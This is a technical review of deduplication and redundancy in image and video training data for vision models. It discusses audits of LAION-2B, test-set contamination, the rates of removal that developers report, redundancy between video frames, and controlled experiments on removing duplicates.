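Deduplication that compares images only within a cluster misses copies assigned to different clusters. Searching several nearby clusters for each image finds more of these copies. *Motif-Video 2B* searches 16 clusters and retrieves 64 neighbours per clip. It represents each clip by its tenth frame, which keeps the search small and avoids many opening logos. However, this could also treat two different clips as duplicates if they begin with the same view, such as two answers from one interview.

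Most pipelines then link every matching pair and treat all the items connected by a chain of links as one group, even if the items at its ends look nothing alike. One of the classifiers tested by Liu and colleagues, which compared both images and captions, made no false match among 9,494 labelled test pairs. But when they linked all its matches across 50,000 records, one group grew to 33,362 records, and 7.7 million pairs of test records with different pictures were grouped together. Limiting groups to five records cut that number to 385. The limit has to suit the data, however. When they added groups of up to 40 true copies, a limit of five split them and F1 fell to 0.30.

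Finally, the program chooses which member of each group to keep. *Motif-Video 2B* scores clips by resolution, frame rate and file size, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that it tends to keep the least recompressed copy.

### Audits of public collections

LAION-2B, the English part of a public collection from the non-profit LAION, has 2.32 billion captioned web images. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023), Webster, Simon and colleagues searched it for copies in several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory.

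The search for duplicates started from CLIP embeddings that LAION had already computed. In the version that found the most copies, each embedding has 1,024 four-byte numbers, so the whole set would fill about 9.5 TB. A small network first reduced each embedding to 128 numbers. The program then split these into four pieces and replaced each piece with the one-byte index of the closest of 256 typical pieces. The resulting codes for the whole collection take up only about 9 GB.

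Compression this strong distorts distances, by different amounts in different parts of the collection, and a fixed threshold worked poorly. Copies of an image, however, tend to get the same code. If $d(x,y)$ is the distance from the embedding of image $x$ to the compressed version of image $y$, the program compares $y$ with $x$ itself and counts it as a copy if

$$\frac{|d(x,x)-d(x,y)|}{d(x,x)} < 0.01.$$

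This search found 682 million duplicates, 29% of the collection. Two other versions of the search, using a smaller CLIP model, found 625 million and 640 million. Webster and colleagues round the result to 700 million, or about a third.

To check the result, they drew 100,000 of the images labelled as duplicates and compared their uncompressed embeddings, using a threshold that, on inspection, matched only near-duplicates. This confirmed about 91% of the sample, which would leave roughly 620 million duplicates. However, the check still relied on CLIP, and they had not yet compared the images themselves.

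A second check, an exhaustive search for 10,000 samples, gives limited support. The uncompressed embeddings marked 9,000 of the samples as near-duplicates, so a program that called everything a duplicate would have scored 90%. Webster and colleagues note this imbalance and conclude that their method probably misses some copies. The 29% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

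The share of duplicates changes again if records are matched by caption. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), 1.25 billion records in the same collection, or 54%, share a caption with another record. These records form 342 million groups, and keeping one from each would remove 913 million records, or 39% of the collection. Either percentage is a defensible measure of duplication by caption. In the collections that record web addresses, repeated addresses were about a tenth as common as repeated text. The second most frequent address in LAION-2B, with 27,162 occurrences, leads to a blank white image.

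A few pictures account for a large number of copies. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) examined 8 million LAION-2B images, linked those with a similarity above 0.7, and found about 50 groups of at least 250 images. Together these groups held 45,000 images, an average of 900 each and 0.6% of the sample.

Hand-labelled data sets also contain duplicates. *Déjà Vu* found that duplicates made up 10.4% of ImageNet-22k, which has 14.2 million photographs sorted into about 22,000 categories. The share was 1% in the smaller ImageNet-1k and 9.5% in Tiny Images, a collection of thumbnails. The largest groups of duplicates in ImageNet-22k were error images that photo sites such as Flickr had returned in place of missing photographs. Apart from these, the most repeated picture was a flower that appeared in 72 categories, so a classifier trained on all its copies would receive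 conflicting labels for the same image.

### Test images in the training data

If a copy of a test image appears in the training data, the model may recognise that particular image, and its score will overstate how well it handles new ones.

Cherti and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used pHash codes to search LAION-400M, an earlier collection of about 400 million pairs, for images from common test sets. They found 1.02% of ImageNet's images and 1.12% of COCO's. The shares were only 0.03% for CIFAR-10 and 0.02% for CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. The highest were 3.80% for ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, and 5.15% for ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. Some of the matches for drawings were false, because pHash does not reliably distinguish between pictures with plain backgrounds.

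Removing the matching images from the two test sets hardly changed the accuracy of their ViT-H/14 model, which dropped from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and rose from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch. These figures also give the accuracy on the matching images alone. If a share $f$ of the test set matches, the total accuracy is

$$a = f\,a_{\text{match}} + (1-f)\,a_{\text{rest}}.$$

For ImageNet-R, $a_{\text{match}}$ is about 92%, slightly above the 89% on the remaining images. For ImageNet-Sketch, it is about 66%, no better than on the remaining images. So the model gained little or nothing from matching images, and there were too few of them to change the score.

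Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M for test images, but they had trained ViT-H/14 on LAION-2B, which LAION assembled separately and which is more than five times as large. LAION-2B may contain test images that the search could not find.

Other developers remove the overlap with benchmarks before training. For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) deleted near-duplicates of every test and validation image in the benchmarks they used.

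### What developers remove

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA's report on video models for robots and self-driving cars, describes a deduplication step that removed about 30% of the clips that had passed earlier filters. The pipeline first cut about 20 million hours of video into shots and dropped clips that were static, shaky or covered in added text. It then computed embeddings with the video model InternVideo2, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, compared clips within each cluster, and kept the highest-resolution clip from each set of duplicates.

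About 100 million clips remained for pretraining, each at most 60 seconds long, so they total at most 1.7 million hours, or about 8% of the original video. NVIDIA's next report, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), starts from 35 million hours and over 6 billion clips and keeps 200 million clips, about 3%, after deduplication, several quality filters and a final check by a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text. For images, the search in *HiDream-O1-Image* removed about 20% of the candidates before any quality filtering.

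To train DINOv2, a self-supervised model from Meta, Oquab and colleagues both removed duplicates and selected web images similar to those in existing data sets. They collected 1.2 billion unique images from web pages after removing copies by hashing, discarding unsafe pictures and blurring faces. They then removed near-duplicates with a copy-detection network and used existing data sets, including ImageNet and Google Landmarks, as seeds. For each image in a large seed set, they retrieved the four most similar web images, so the 1,580,470 images in Google Landmarks yielded 6,321,880 more. Retrieving many more than four also seemed to give good matches, but different seeds then led to the same images. For small seed sets, they drew images from the clusters that contained the seeds. The resulting data set, LVD-142M, has 142 million images, including several of the seed sets.

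Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, selected 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion Instagram pictures. They grouped similar images into clusters, repeatedly grouped those into larger clusters, and then sampled evenly from the top level down. They added images retrieved with DINOv2's method and images from standard data sets. *SigLino* (2025) uses the same clustering method, with 20 million clusters at the lowest level and 20,000 at the highest, to select 200 million images from 2.3 billion. An equal share for each top cluster would be 10,000 images, so a cluster of a million sunset pictures would lose 99% of them, while a cluster of 8,000 rare insect pictures would keep them all. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a simpler pipeline that retrieves about 143 million images from 2 billion with DINOv2's method and adds 17 million from existing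 data sets.

| Report | Unit | Starting pool | Kept | Method | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* | Clips that passed filters | Not stated | About 70% | Distances within 10,000 clusters | Not stated |
| *HiDream-O1-Image* | Images | Not stated | About 80% | SSCD within 16,000 clusters | Not stated |
| *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* | Clips | Over 6 billion | 200 million (3%) | Quality filters and semantic deduplication | Not stated |
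| Oquab and colleagues | Images | 1.2 billion | 142 million (12%) | Copy detection, then retrieval | Usually 4 images per seed |
| Siméoni and colleagues | Images | About 17 billion | 1,689 million (10%) | Balanced sampling from clusters | Size of the sample |
| *SigLino* | Images | 2.3 billion | 200 million (9%) | Balanced sampling from clusters | Size of the sample |
| *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* | Images | About 2 billion | About 143 million (7%) | Retrieval, then deduplication | Similarity to seed images |

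Only the rows for *HiDream-O1-Image* and NVIDIA's first report isolate the effect of deduplication, and the two are not comparable because one covers images before quality filtering and the other covers clips after it. Neither report states its threshold. Many developers publish less. *Motif-Video 2B* states its threshold but not how much it removed. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes searching for duplicates with hashes and CLIP embeddings but gives no figure for either method. *Visko Orbis 1.0* omits its totals, which are kept in an internal record.

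The low percentages in the other rows mostly reflect how much data the developers wanted. *SigLino* would keep 200 million images even from a pool with no duplicates. One quality filter in NVIDIA's first report drops the lowest-scoring 15% of clips, so it would remove 15% of even an excellent collection.

Retrieval also discards images that are good matches. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reproduces the list of sources behind LVD-142M. Using images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art as queries, the pipeline retrieved 62.9 million web images, but Oquab and colleagues capped the number kept at 1 million. The other 98% had passed the same similarity test, so their removal is not evidence of low quality. NVIDIA's pipeline discards animation and video game footage because it might teach a model unrealistic motion, but a developer building a cartoon generator would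 want the animation.

Training runs are better evidence of the value of curation than removal rates. To compare datasets for DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues trained the same kind of network on LVD-142M, ImageNet-22k and uncurated web images. LVD-142M gave the best results on most benchmarks. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, concludes from these runs that data quality mattered even more than size. Siméoni and colleagues ran a similar comparison for DINOv3, and their mixed dataset outperformed both the raw pool and datasets built by clustering or retrieval alone.

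These experiments measure the effect of selection as a whole, so they cannot separate the benefit of removing copies from the benefit of choosing relevant pictures. DINOv2's seeds also include images from the Met, Oxford and Paris collections, which resemble the tests used to judge the model. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* notes this and uses general web images instead. Some of LVD-142M's advantage may therefore come from this resemblance and might not extend to a model intended for X-rays.

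### Copies with different captions

Two records with the same picture may still give an image-text model different information if their captions differ. For example, one caption might mention a long-haired cat on a white bed, while another for the same photograph mentions a cat and a small television in a bedroom. Deleting either record would remove details that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues measured this loss on 237 records in 50 groups. Keeping only the record with the highest CLIP score in each group deleted 187 records. Two AI models checked whether each deleted caption contained a fact missing from the remaining captions. Both models flagged 70 deletions as losing a fact, and at least one model flagged 141.

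The team's own system, VL-Dedup, evaluates pictures and captions separately. It first groups records that show the same thing, up to a maximum group size. A vision-language model then compares the pairs within each group and keeps records whose captions add facts, while a human reviews records with doubtful captions. On the same 237 records, the system kept 183, sent 26 to review and deleted 28, of which 5 to 15 lost a fact. Deleting 28 records chosen at random from the simpler method's deletions would lose a fact in 10.5 to 21.1 cases on average. The ranges overlap, so most of the improvement in the total comes from deleting fewer records, and a smaller part may come from choosing them better.

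Captions can be wrong as well as repeated. Liu and colleagues tested whether their system could find wrong captions by giving some images captions taken from others. The system scores each record separately, combining its CLIP score with the vision-language model's judgement of whether the caption fits, and it found the swapped captions with an F1 of 0.94. F1 was only 0.65 when the same model judged two records together.

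Comparing captions alone does not solve the problem. In the same tests, a text-matching program grouped together the two records in each of the 634 pairs that had identical captions but different pictures, so keeping one record from each group would have deleted pictures that were not copies.

Deleting a record probably loses a fact less often on the web than in these tests. Many of the test pictures come from COCO, where several people wrote separate captions for each image, whereas more than half the records in LAION-2B share their caption with another record. Liu and colleagues have not yet trained models on the records that each method keeps, so it is not known how much the lost facts matter for training.

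## How much changes from one video frame to the next

Removing duplicate files leaves the repetition inside each recording, where neighbouring frames are usually similar but not identical. Measuring this repetition requires a predictor, such as a person, a statistical model, a video encoder or a network in training. If a predictor gives probability $q$ to the value that actually comes next, an ideal code based on its predictions uses $-\log_2 q$ bits for that value. A predictor that gives the right grey level a probability of one half needs one bit, and one that gives all 256 levels equal probability needs eight. The average number of bits cannot fall below the entropy, which is the average for a perfect predictor. An imperfect predictor therefore underestimates the redundancy, and a better one would reveal more of it.

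### Guessing missing pixels

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the redundancy of English from people's guesses at the next letter of a text. Daniel Kersten's *Predictability and redundancy of natural images* (1987) applied the method to pictures. Observers restored missing pixels in images of 128 by 128 pixels with 16 grey levels. The redundancy ranged from 46% for foliage to 74% for a face. Since 16 levels take 4 bits, that leaves about 2.2 bits per pixel for foliage and 1.0 for the face. When a picture was almost complete, a simple program that used only the nearest pixels did as well as the people.

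Other work suggests that much of the local redundancy lies between pairs of pixels. Petrov and Zhaoping (2003), in *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, found that correlations among three pixels added only about 4%. Longer-range structure is harder to measure. The usual method estimates the redundancy of a small patch and divides by the number of pixels, but pixels at the edge have fewer neighbours to predict them, which lowers the estimate. *New Estimate for the Redundancy of Natural Images* instead measures how much information a growing neighbourhood gives about a single pixel.

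Neural networks can now do the predicting. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network that assigns a probability to any grey image of 64 by 64 pixels. It gave an entropy of 4.20 bits per 8-bit pixel for ImageNet photographs, so slightly under half of the raw data is redundant. The most probable test image was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times as probable as the least probable. Small objects on blank backgrounds were the most probable and dense textures the least, which fits Kersten's contrast between the face and the foliage.

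The two studies' percentages are not comparable because they depend on how finely the pixels are stored. Petrov and Zhaoping found that the information neighbouring pixels share stops growing once pixels are stored at about 6 bits each, so finer grey levels mostly add bits that cannot be predicted from the neighbours. Camera noise also adds unpredictable bits, about 3 per pixel for noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels, even when the scene is static.

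### Most of the change is movement

In *Spatiotemporal Coupling and Scaling of Natural Images and Human Visual Sensitivities*, Dong analysed 1,049 two-second clips, some from feature films such as *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and some filmed for the study. In a typical pair of frames 33 milliseconds apart, only a small part of the image changed significantly.

Dong then measured how strongly brightness varies at each level of detail and at each speed of change. The result matched a simple model in which ordinary still pictures slide past the camera at various speeds, with slow movement more common than fast. A pattern with $f$ stripes per degree of the visual field, moving at $v$ degrees a second, makes a fixed point flicker

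$$\omega = f v$$

times a second. At 2 degrees a second, a pattern with one stripe every two degrees flickers once a second and one with five stripes per degree flickers ten times. Fine detail at a fixed pixel therefore loses its correlation much sooner than coarse detail.

The estimate of how many independent frames an hour of video contains depends on whether change is measured in pixels or embeddings. Pixel values can become unpredictable from their past values within a fraction of a second, even though nothing new has come into view. Embeddings depend less on exact positions. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) measured an average similarity of 0.665 between frames in a batch from a walking-tour video, against 0.004 for shuffled ImageNet photographs.

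### What encoders save

Most change between frames is movement, so video encoders can predict much of a frame from how its blocks moved, which they store as motion vectors. In a steady pan across a building, nearly every block has the same motion vector and a small residual, so the frame takes few bits even though almost every pixel has changed.

Song and colleagues stored their robot recordings in H.264 and in AV1, a newer video standard, as well as in JPEG and H.265, again with nearly the same pixel error.

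| Format | Frames stored without prediction from other frames | MiB per episode |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | All | 121.5 |
| AV1 | 1 in 2 | 29.5 |
| H.264 | 1 in 32 | 20.7 |
| H.265 | 1 in 32 | 12.2 |

The AV1 row gives a rough split of the tenfold gap between JPEG and H.265 into savings from compressing single frames and savings from predicting one frame from another. AV1 stores half of its frames without reference to other frames. Storing every frame this way would take between 29.5 MiB, if prediction saved nothing, and 58.9 MiB, if the predicted frames took no space. Without prediction between frames, AV1 would therefore need 2.1 to 4.1 times less space than JPEG. If H.265 compresses single frames about as well as AV1, prediction between frames accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4 to 4.8.

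Two details of the comparison probably inflate the gap. The JPEGs kept colour at full resolution, whereas most video files store it at lower resolution. The source recordings were already compressed with H.264, which removes some of the noise that makes raw camera frames harder to predict from one another. One of the three collections, RoboCasa, comes from a simulator and has no camera noise.

Prediction also gets worse as frames get further apart in time. Song and colleagues predicted each remaining frame from only the stand-alone frames on either side of it. Files were smallest with a stand-alone frame every 8 frames and 4.7% larger with one every 32, because predicting over longer gaps added more data than using fewer stand-alone frames saved.

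Encoders reach such small sizes mainly because they don't have to reproduce the pixels exactly. A 1080p stream at 5 Mbit/s and 30 frames a second uses 0.08 bits per pixel. The networks that Guth and colleagues compare on colour thumbnails need 3.0 to 3.8 bits for each of a pixel's three colour values, or around 10 bits per pixel, to specify them exactly. Part of the gap arises because thumbnails are harder to predict than large frames, but much of it is detail that the encoder discards. Only training experiments can determine whether losing that detail makes a model worse.

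### Hiding most of a clip

Another indication of redundancy is how much of a clip developers can hide from a masked autoencoder before learning suffers. *VideoMAE* (Tong et al., 2022) got good results with 90% to 95% of a clip hidden. *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (Feichtenhofer et al., 2022) found that hiding 90% worked best, compared with 75% for still images.

VideoMAE usually cuts a 16-frame clip into 1,568 patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and two frames. Hiding 90% of them leaves 157, fewer than the 196 needed to cover the picture once. The encoder network processes only the visible patches, so training also takes much less computation.

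Developers choose the masking ratio by downstream score, so a best ratio of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of a video is redundant. If too little is hidden, a network can fill a gap by copying the same spot from a neighbouring frame, which teaches it almost nothing. VideoMAE prevents this by hiding the same positions in every frame. At the best ratio, the network can still predict the hidden parts, but not by copying alone.

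### Dropping patches that have not changed

After pretraining, a video network normally processes every patch, including those that repeat. *Don't Look Twice* (Choudhury, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that removes the repeats before the network runs. It compares each patch with the patch at the same position just before it. If the difference is below a threshold, it drops the later patch and records how long the earlier one lasted, much as run-length encoding shortens "aaaabb" to "a4b2".

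They fine-tuned a large video network to recognise actions in Kinetics-400, a collection of short web clips, at three frame rates.

| Frames per second | Patches, all (millions) | Patches, after dropping (millions) | Accuracy, all (%) | Accuracy, after dropping (%) | Hours, all | Hours, after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 380 | 270 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 21.6 | 15.4 |
| 15 | 750 | 480 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 45.2 | 27.4 |
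| 30 | 1,500 | 820 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 110 | 52.3 |

At every frame rate, dropping unchanged patches lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points and cut training time by 29% to 52%. Using four times as many frames raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points and made training about five times as long, or 3.4 times as long with dropping. The networks had been pretrained at 7.5 frames a second, so these results may understate the value of higher rates.

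Dropping patches at random was often nearly as good. Dropping the same number at random during fine-tuning lowered the large network's accuracy on Kinetics-400 to 83.1%, but left it unchanged at 74.3% on Something-Something, a collection of videos of simple actions with objects. Many patches can therefore be dropped without checking whether they changed.

The share of patches that the program removes depends heavily on how much the camera moves. The program removes 71% of patches from COIN and 79% from Breakfast, two collections of longer activity videos filmed mostly with fixed cameras. When the camera moves constantly, it removes few patches and gives no speed-up. A video encoder would predict much of the same footage from motion vectors, so the two methods can give very different estimates of how redundant a panning shot is.

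Frames further apart pose a similar problem. In *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025), a filter for unchanged patches still kept 90% of patches at one frame per second. Merging similar scenes afterwards cut the total to 14%, so much of what had changed in the pixels was old content in a slightly different form. *KiToke* (2026) notes that dividing patches into static and moving counts recurring movement as new each time. Its method compares embeddings across the whole video and keeps fewer patches of content that appears often.

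Tasks that need an output for every patch, such as generating video or tracking points, cannot use the method of Choudhury and colleagues directly. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) drops unchanged positions from a compressed representation of the video and uses a second network to fill them in. *Keep-or-Drop?* (2026) learns which pieces to drop instead of using a fixed rule. Of the video collections tested, time-lapse films of the sky needed the fewest pieces, about 317 a clip. But when a stronger penalty cut the number below 7, the reconstructions became much worse.

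Other recent systems read the motion vectors and residuals that video files already contain. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) adds the two signals for each patch and keeps a fixed share of patches, those with the highest totals. *CodecSight* (2026) selects patches by movement and can add back those with large residuals, which catches changes without movement, such as a lamp switching on. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), a model that answers questions about video, also divides the video into groups of frames of varying length. It adds up the bytes used to store predicted frames and starts a new group once the total reaches a quota, so eventful stretches get more groups. In one example it divided 448 frames into 13 groups.

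Motion vectors and residuals can give conflicting measures of how much a frame changes. A steady pan produces large motion vectors but small residuals, so a rule based on movement keeps patches that a rule based on byte count would drop.

### Tasks that one frame can solve

High accuracy after dropping patches may only mean that the test can be passed without them. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model on a single frame from each video and combined several frames only at test time. With enough pretraining, it did better on common tests of video search and question answering than models trained on several frames. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch and colleagues (2022) built a probe that picks one frame from a clip and ignores the order of events, and found that one frame was often enough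 for strong results.

Researchers responded with tests that models cannot solve from a single frame. Lei and colleagues based theirs on the Something-Something video dataset, where one still rarely shows whether a hand is pushing a cup to the left or to the right. Cores and colleagues designed *TVBench* (2024) so that the order of frames matters, and most video-language models of the time scored close to chance on it.

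LLaVA-OneVision-2 includes a test, JumpScore, that asks a model to find particular moments in fast, repetitive movement whose cycles look much alike. Choosing patches using the motion vectors, residuals and byte counts in the video file scored 9.7 points higher than sampling whole frames with the same number of patches. Sampling whole frames still worked better when the answer depended on something small, static or finely detailed, or on an object's exact path.

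### Predictable material that still matters

A frame can take few bytes to encode and still contain the most important movement in a video. If a hand takes a wallet in the corner of a security video, the change may affect only 2 of the frame's 196 patches, and a program that ranks frames by bytes would place it far below a frame of leaves blowing in the wind. Checking each patch separately avoids this problem but can miss slow changes. A shadow creeping across a floor may change each patch by less than the threshold for keeping it at every step, so a program that compares only consecutive time steps would drop those patches each time.

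Self-supervised learning adds a further complication, because prediction is how it learns. Let $C_{\text{copy}}$ be the bits needed to describe the next frame when the predictor can only copy and shift blocks from earlier frames, as a video encoder mostly does. Let $C_{\text{best}}$ be the bits needed by the best possible predictor at the same precision. The difference,

$$C_{\text{copy}} - C_{\text{best}},$$

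is what a network could still learn about how scenes change. For a blank wall, both costs are close to zero, and for camera noise both are high, so there is little to learn in either case. When a ball rolls behind a box, however, an encoder has to spend bits on it when it reappears, whereas a network that has learned how objects move could predict much of what it will look like and where it will emerge. The size of a video file reflects only $C_{\text{copy}}$, so a small file may contain plenty to learn from and a large one very little.

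## Experiments that remove duplicate or redundant images

Researchers can use similarity scores to find images that repeat others, but they have to train models to learn whether removing those images hurts performance. Removing data changes several things at once, so the answer depends on what they compare.

### Controls

Suppose a developer removes half of the images in a collection and trains for the same number of epochs. The model gets half as many distinct images and half as many updates, and either change could lower its score. If the score doesn't fall, the collection may have been larger than the model needed, so that removing any other half would have worked equally well.

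An informative experiment therefore keeps the model and the number of updates the same, and adds a random subset of equal size as a control. Write $D$ for the full collection, $D'$ for the collection after removal and $R$ for the random subset. The change in score then splits into two parts:

$$S(D') - S(D) = [S(R) - S(D)] + [S(D') - S(R)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of having fewer images, and the second is the effect of choosing which ones to drop. Either effect can be smaller than the difference between two runs that start from different random parameters, so repeated runs are also important.

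Copies of test images in the training data can also distort the result. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100. Removing training images may therefore lower a network's score without making it worse at classifying new images.

### Removing semantic duplicates from LAION

SemDeDup, the algorithm that Abbas and colleagues introduced, has four steps:

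1. A pretrained CLIP model computes an embedding of each image. The captions play no part.
2. K-means sorts the embeddings into 50,000 clusters.
3. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the image least similar to the cluster's centroid and drops the others.

The published pseudo-code combines the last two steps. It sorts a cluster from the farthest image to the nearest and drops every image that resembles an earlier one, even if it has already dropped that earlier image. It can therefore reduce a chain of matches to one image.

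Abbas and colleagues ran SemDeDup on 440 million image-caption pairs from LAION-2B that an earlier filter had selected for informative captions. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another had about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. The procedure took about 110 GPU-hours, or 1% of the 11,541 needed to train on the full set.

They then trained CLIP models for 32 epochs each on the data that remained at different thresholds. They used ImageNet only for testing, without further training. The random subset in the 63% row has 60% of the data.

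| Share kept | Similarity threshold | ImageNet, deduplicated (%) | ImageNet, random subset (%) | 24 tasks, deduplicated (%) | 24 tasks, random subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 68.74 | – | 54.12 | – |
| 80% | 0.999 | 68.80 | 68.29 | 55.41 | 53.77 |
| 72% | 0.970 | 68.93 | – | 55.43 | – |
| 63% | 0.930 | 68.66 | 66.12 | 55.66 | 52.56 |
| 50% | 0.876 | 68.27 | – | 52.44 | – |
| 40% | 0.835 | 66.90 | 64.82 | 52.91 | 51.21 |
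| 20% | 0.740 | 60.24 | 58.86 | 49.40 | 47.73 |

Removing up to 37% of the pairs barely changed ImageNet accuracy, and removing half lowered it by 0.5 points. Removing 40% at random lowered it by 2.6 points. At the lowest thresholds, the program also removes many different pictures of similar things, and its advantage over random removal shrinks to 1.4 points.

The averages over 24 tasks are less reliable. With 63% of the data kept, the average rose by 1.5 points, but 0.6 of that came from one task, recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), where accuracy rose from 33% to 49%. Training on a random 80% of the data also raised MNIST accuracy, to 44%, so much of the change is unrelated to duplicates. For the model trained on 50% of the data, Abbas and colleagues give a second average, 54.59, which would put it slightly above the model trained on the full set instead of below it. But the scores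 they list for the 24 tasks average 52.44.

Deduplication lowered accuracy more clearly on 233 million LAION pairs without the earlier filter. Training on the 55% of pairs that were kept gave an ImageNet accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 64.6% for the full set and 61.3% for a random subset.

Accuracy changed little with the choice of which image to keep from each group or which model produced the embeddings. With 40% of the data kept, accuracy was 66.90% whether the algorithm kept the image farthest from the centroid or a random one, and 66.73% when it kept the nearest. With embeddings from a CLIP model that OpenAI had trained on other data, it was 66.96%.

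### Giving every model the same number of updates

Abbas and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, so the model trained on 40% of the pairs got only 40% of the updates. They also trained models on deduplicated sets for as many updates as the model trained on the full set. This raised accuracy with 40% of the data from 66.90% to 68.35%, so about 1.5 points of the original 1.8-point loss came from shorter training. Models trained this way on 50%, 60% and 70% of the data reached 68.92%, 69.04% and 69.14%, slightly above the full set's 68.74%.

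Those gains are too small to mean much. With half the data, a model given 75% of the updates reached 69.21%, more than the model given all the updates, so differences of 0.3 points may well be chance. These runs also lack random subsets for comparison.

Gadre and colleagues include such subsets in their experiments, which fix the number of samples seen at 128 million for the medium pool and 1.28 billion for the large one.

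| Share kept at random | ImageNet accuracy, medium pool (%) | ImageNet accuracy, large pool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.6 | 45.9 |
| 50% | 17.1 | 45.3 |
| 25% | 15.5 | 44.7 |
| 10% | 10.7 | 42.6 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 13.5 |

At equal compute, training on even a random half of either pool gives almost the same accuracy as training on all of it. A result such as "half the data at almost no loss" is therefore weak evidence for a method of choosing images unless a random half does worse. How much data can be removed also depends on the size of the pool. Training on a random tenth of the large pool lowers accuracy by 3.3 points out of 46, whereas training on a random tenth of the medium pool, which has only 12.8 million pairs, lowers it by more than a third.

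In an appendix, Gadre and colleagues directly tested removing duplicates. They searched the medium pool for duplicates using the compressed CLIP embeddings that Webster and colleagues used on LAION-2B, but with much looser thresholds. From each group of matches, they kept the image-text pair with the highest CLIP score. They did this both on the whole pool and on the 30% of it with the highest CLIP scores.

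| Training set | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average of 38 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 128 | 17.6 | 25.8 |
| Duplicates removed, threshold 0.1 | 99.8 | 19.5 | 27.5 |
| Duplicates removed, threshold 0.2 | 85.9 | 20.0 | 27.7 |
| Duplicates removed, threshold 0.5 | 29.6 | 22.7 | 29.5 |
| Filter only | 38.4 | 28.5 | 33.8 |
| Filter, then threshold 0.1 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 33.7 |
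| Filter, then threshold 0.2 | 30.6 | 28.9 | 33.7 |
| Filter, then threshold 0.5 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 31.1 |

Without the filter, removing duplicates raised ImageNet accuracy by 2 to 5 points, while randomly removing similar amounts of data lowered it. But deduplication also filtered for quality, because it kept the best-captioned image in each group. Dropping the quarter of the pool with the lowest CLIP scores, without deduplicating, gave 21.1% accuracy, better than deduplication at the two stricter thresholds.

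After filtering, removing another 13% or 20% of the pairs as duplicates barely changed accuracy. Every model saw 128 million samples, so the duplicates wasted storage but did little harm to learning. The loosest threshold removed 60% of the filtered pairs and lowered accuracy, which is unsurprising because such a loose threshold removes many images that are not copies.

### Redundant images in labelled collections

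Classifiers trained on hand-labelled photographs allow better controlled tests, because researchers can train them many times. In *Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets*, Birodkar, Mobahi and Bengio (2019) trained a network on a full collection and used its last hidden layer as an embedding. Within each class, they repeatedly merged the most similar groups of images, judging two groups by their least similar members, until the number of groups equalled the number of images they wanted to keep. They then kept the image nearest the centre of each group.

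They then trained networks from scratch on the selected images and on random subsets of equal size. Training ran for 100,000 updates on every CIFAR subset and 120,000 on every ImageNet subset. Each result is the average of ten runs on CIFAR or five on ImageNet.

Removing 10% of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet in this way did not lower accuracy, whereas removing images at random always did. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class against CIFAR-10's 5,000, accuracy fell as soon as any images were removed, although the selected subsets still did slightly better than random ones. The groups were looser in CIFAR-100, where the average distance between a removed image and the one kept in its place was about seven times that in CIFAR-10. Near-duplicates between CIFAR-100's training and test sets may also have contributed to the drop, since a removed training image could have been a copy of a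 test image.

The method saves no compute for the first user because it starts by training a network on the full dataset. It is useful because it shows that at least a tenth of ImageNet was redundant for this kind of network.

Li, Chang and Liu (2021), in *CE-Dedup*, instead used perceptual hashes, which need no trained network. They concluded that over 23% of SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, could be removed without reducing accuracy, though the nearest result in their measurements is 22.4%. In that test, a hash that records whether each pixel of a shrunken image is brighter than its right-hand neighbour cut the training set from 73,255 images to 56,831, and accuracy stayed at 92%. With a looser threshold, the same hash removed 76% of the images and accuracy fell to 87%.

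The evidence from Li and colleagues is limited because they had no random subsets for comparison and trained for a fixed number of epochs. They also removed duplicates from the validation set, so the test images differed from row to row of their results. Some of their training runs failed. In one setting, which removed only 208 of 73,000 images, average accuracy fell to 69% with a standard deviation of 35 points, and so small a removal cannot plausibly have caused that. On CIFAR-10, the hash that did best overall could remove only 0.6% of the images before accuracy began to fall.

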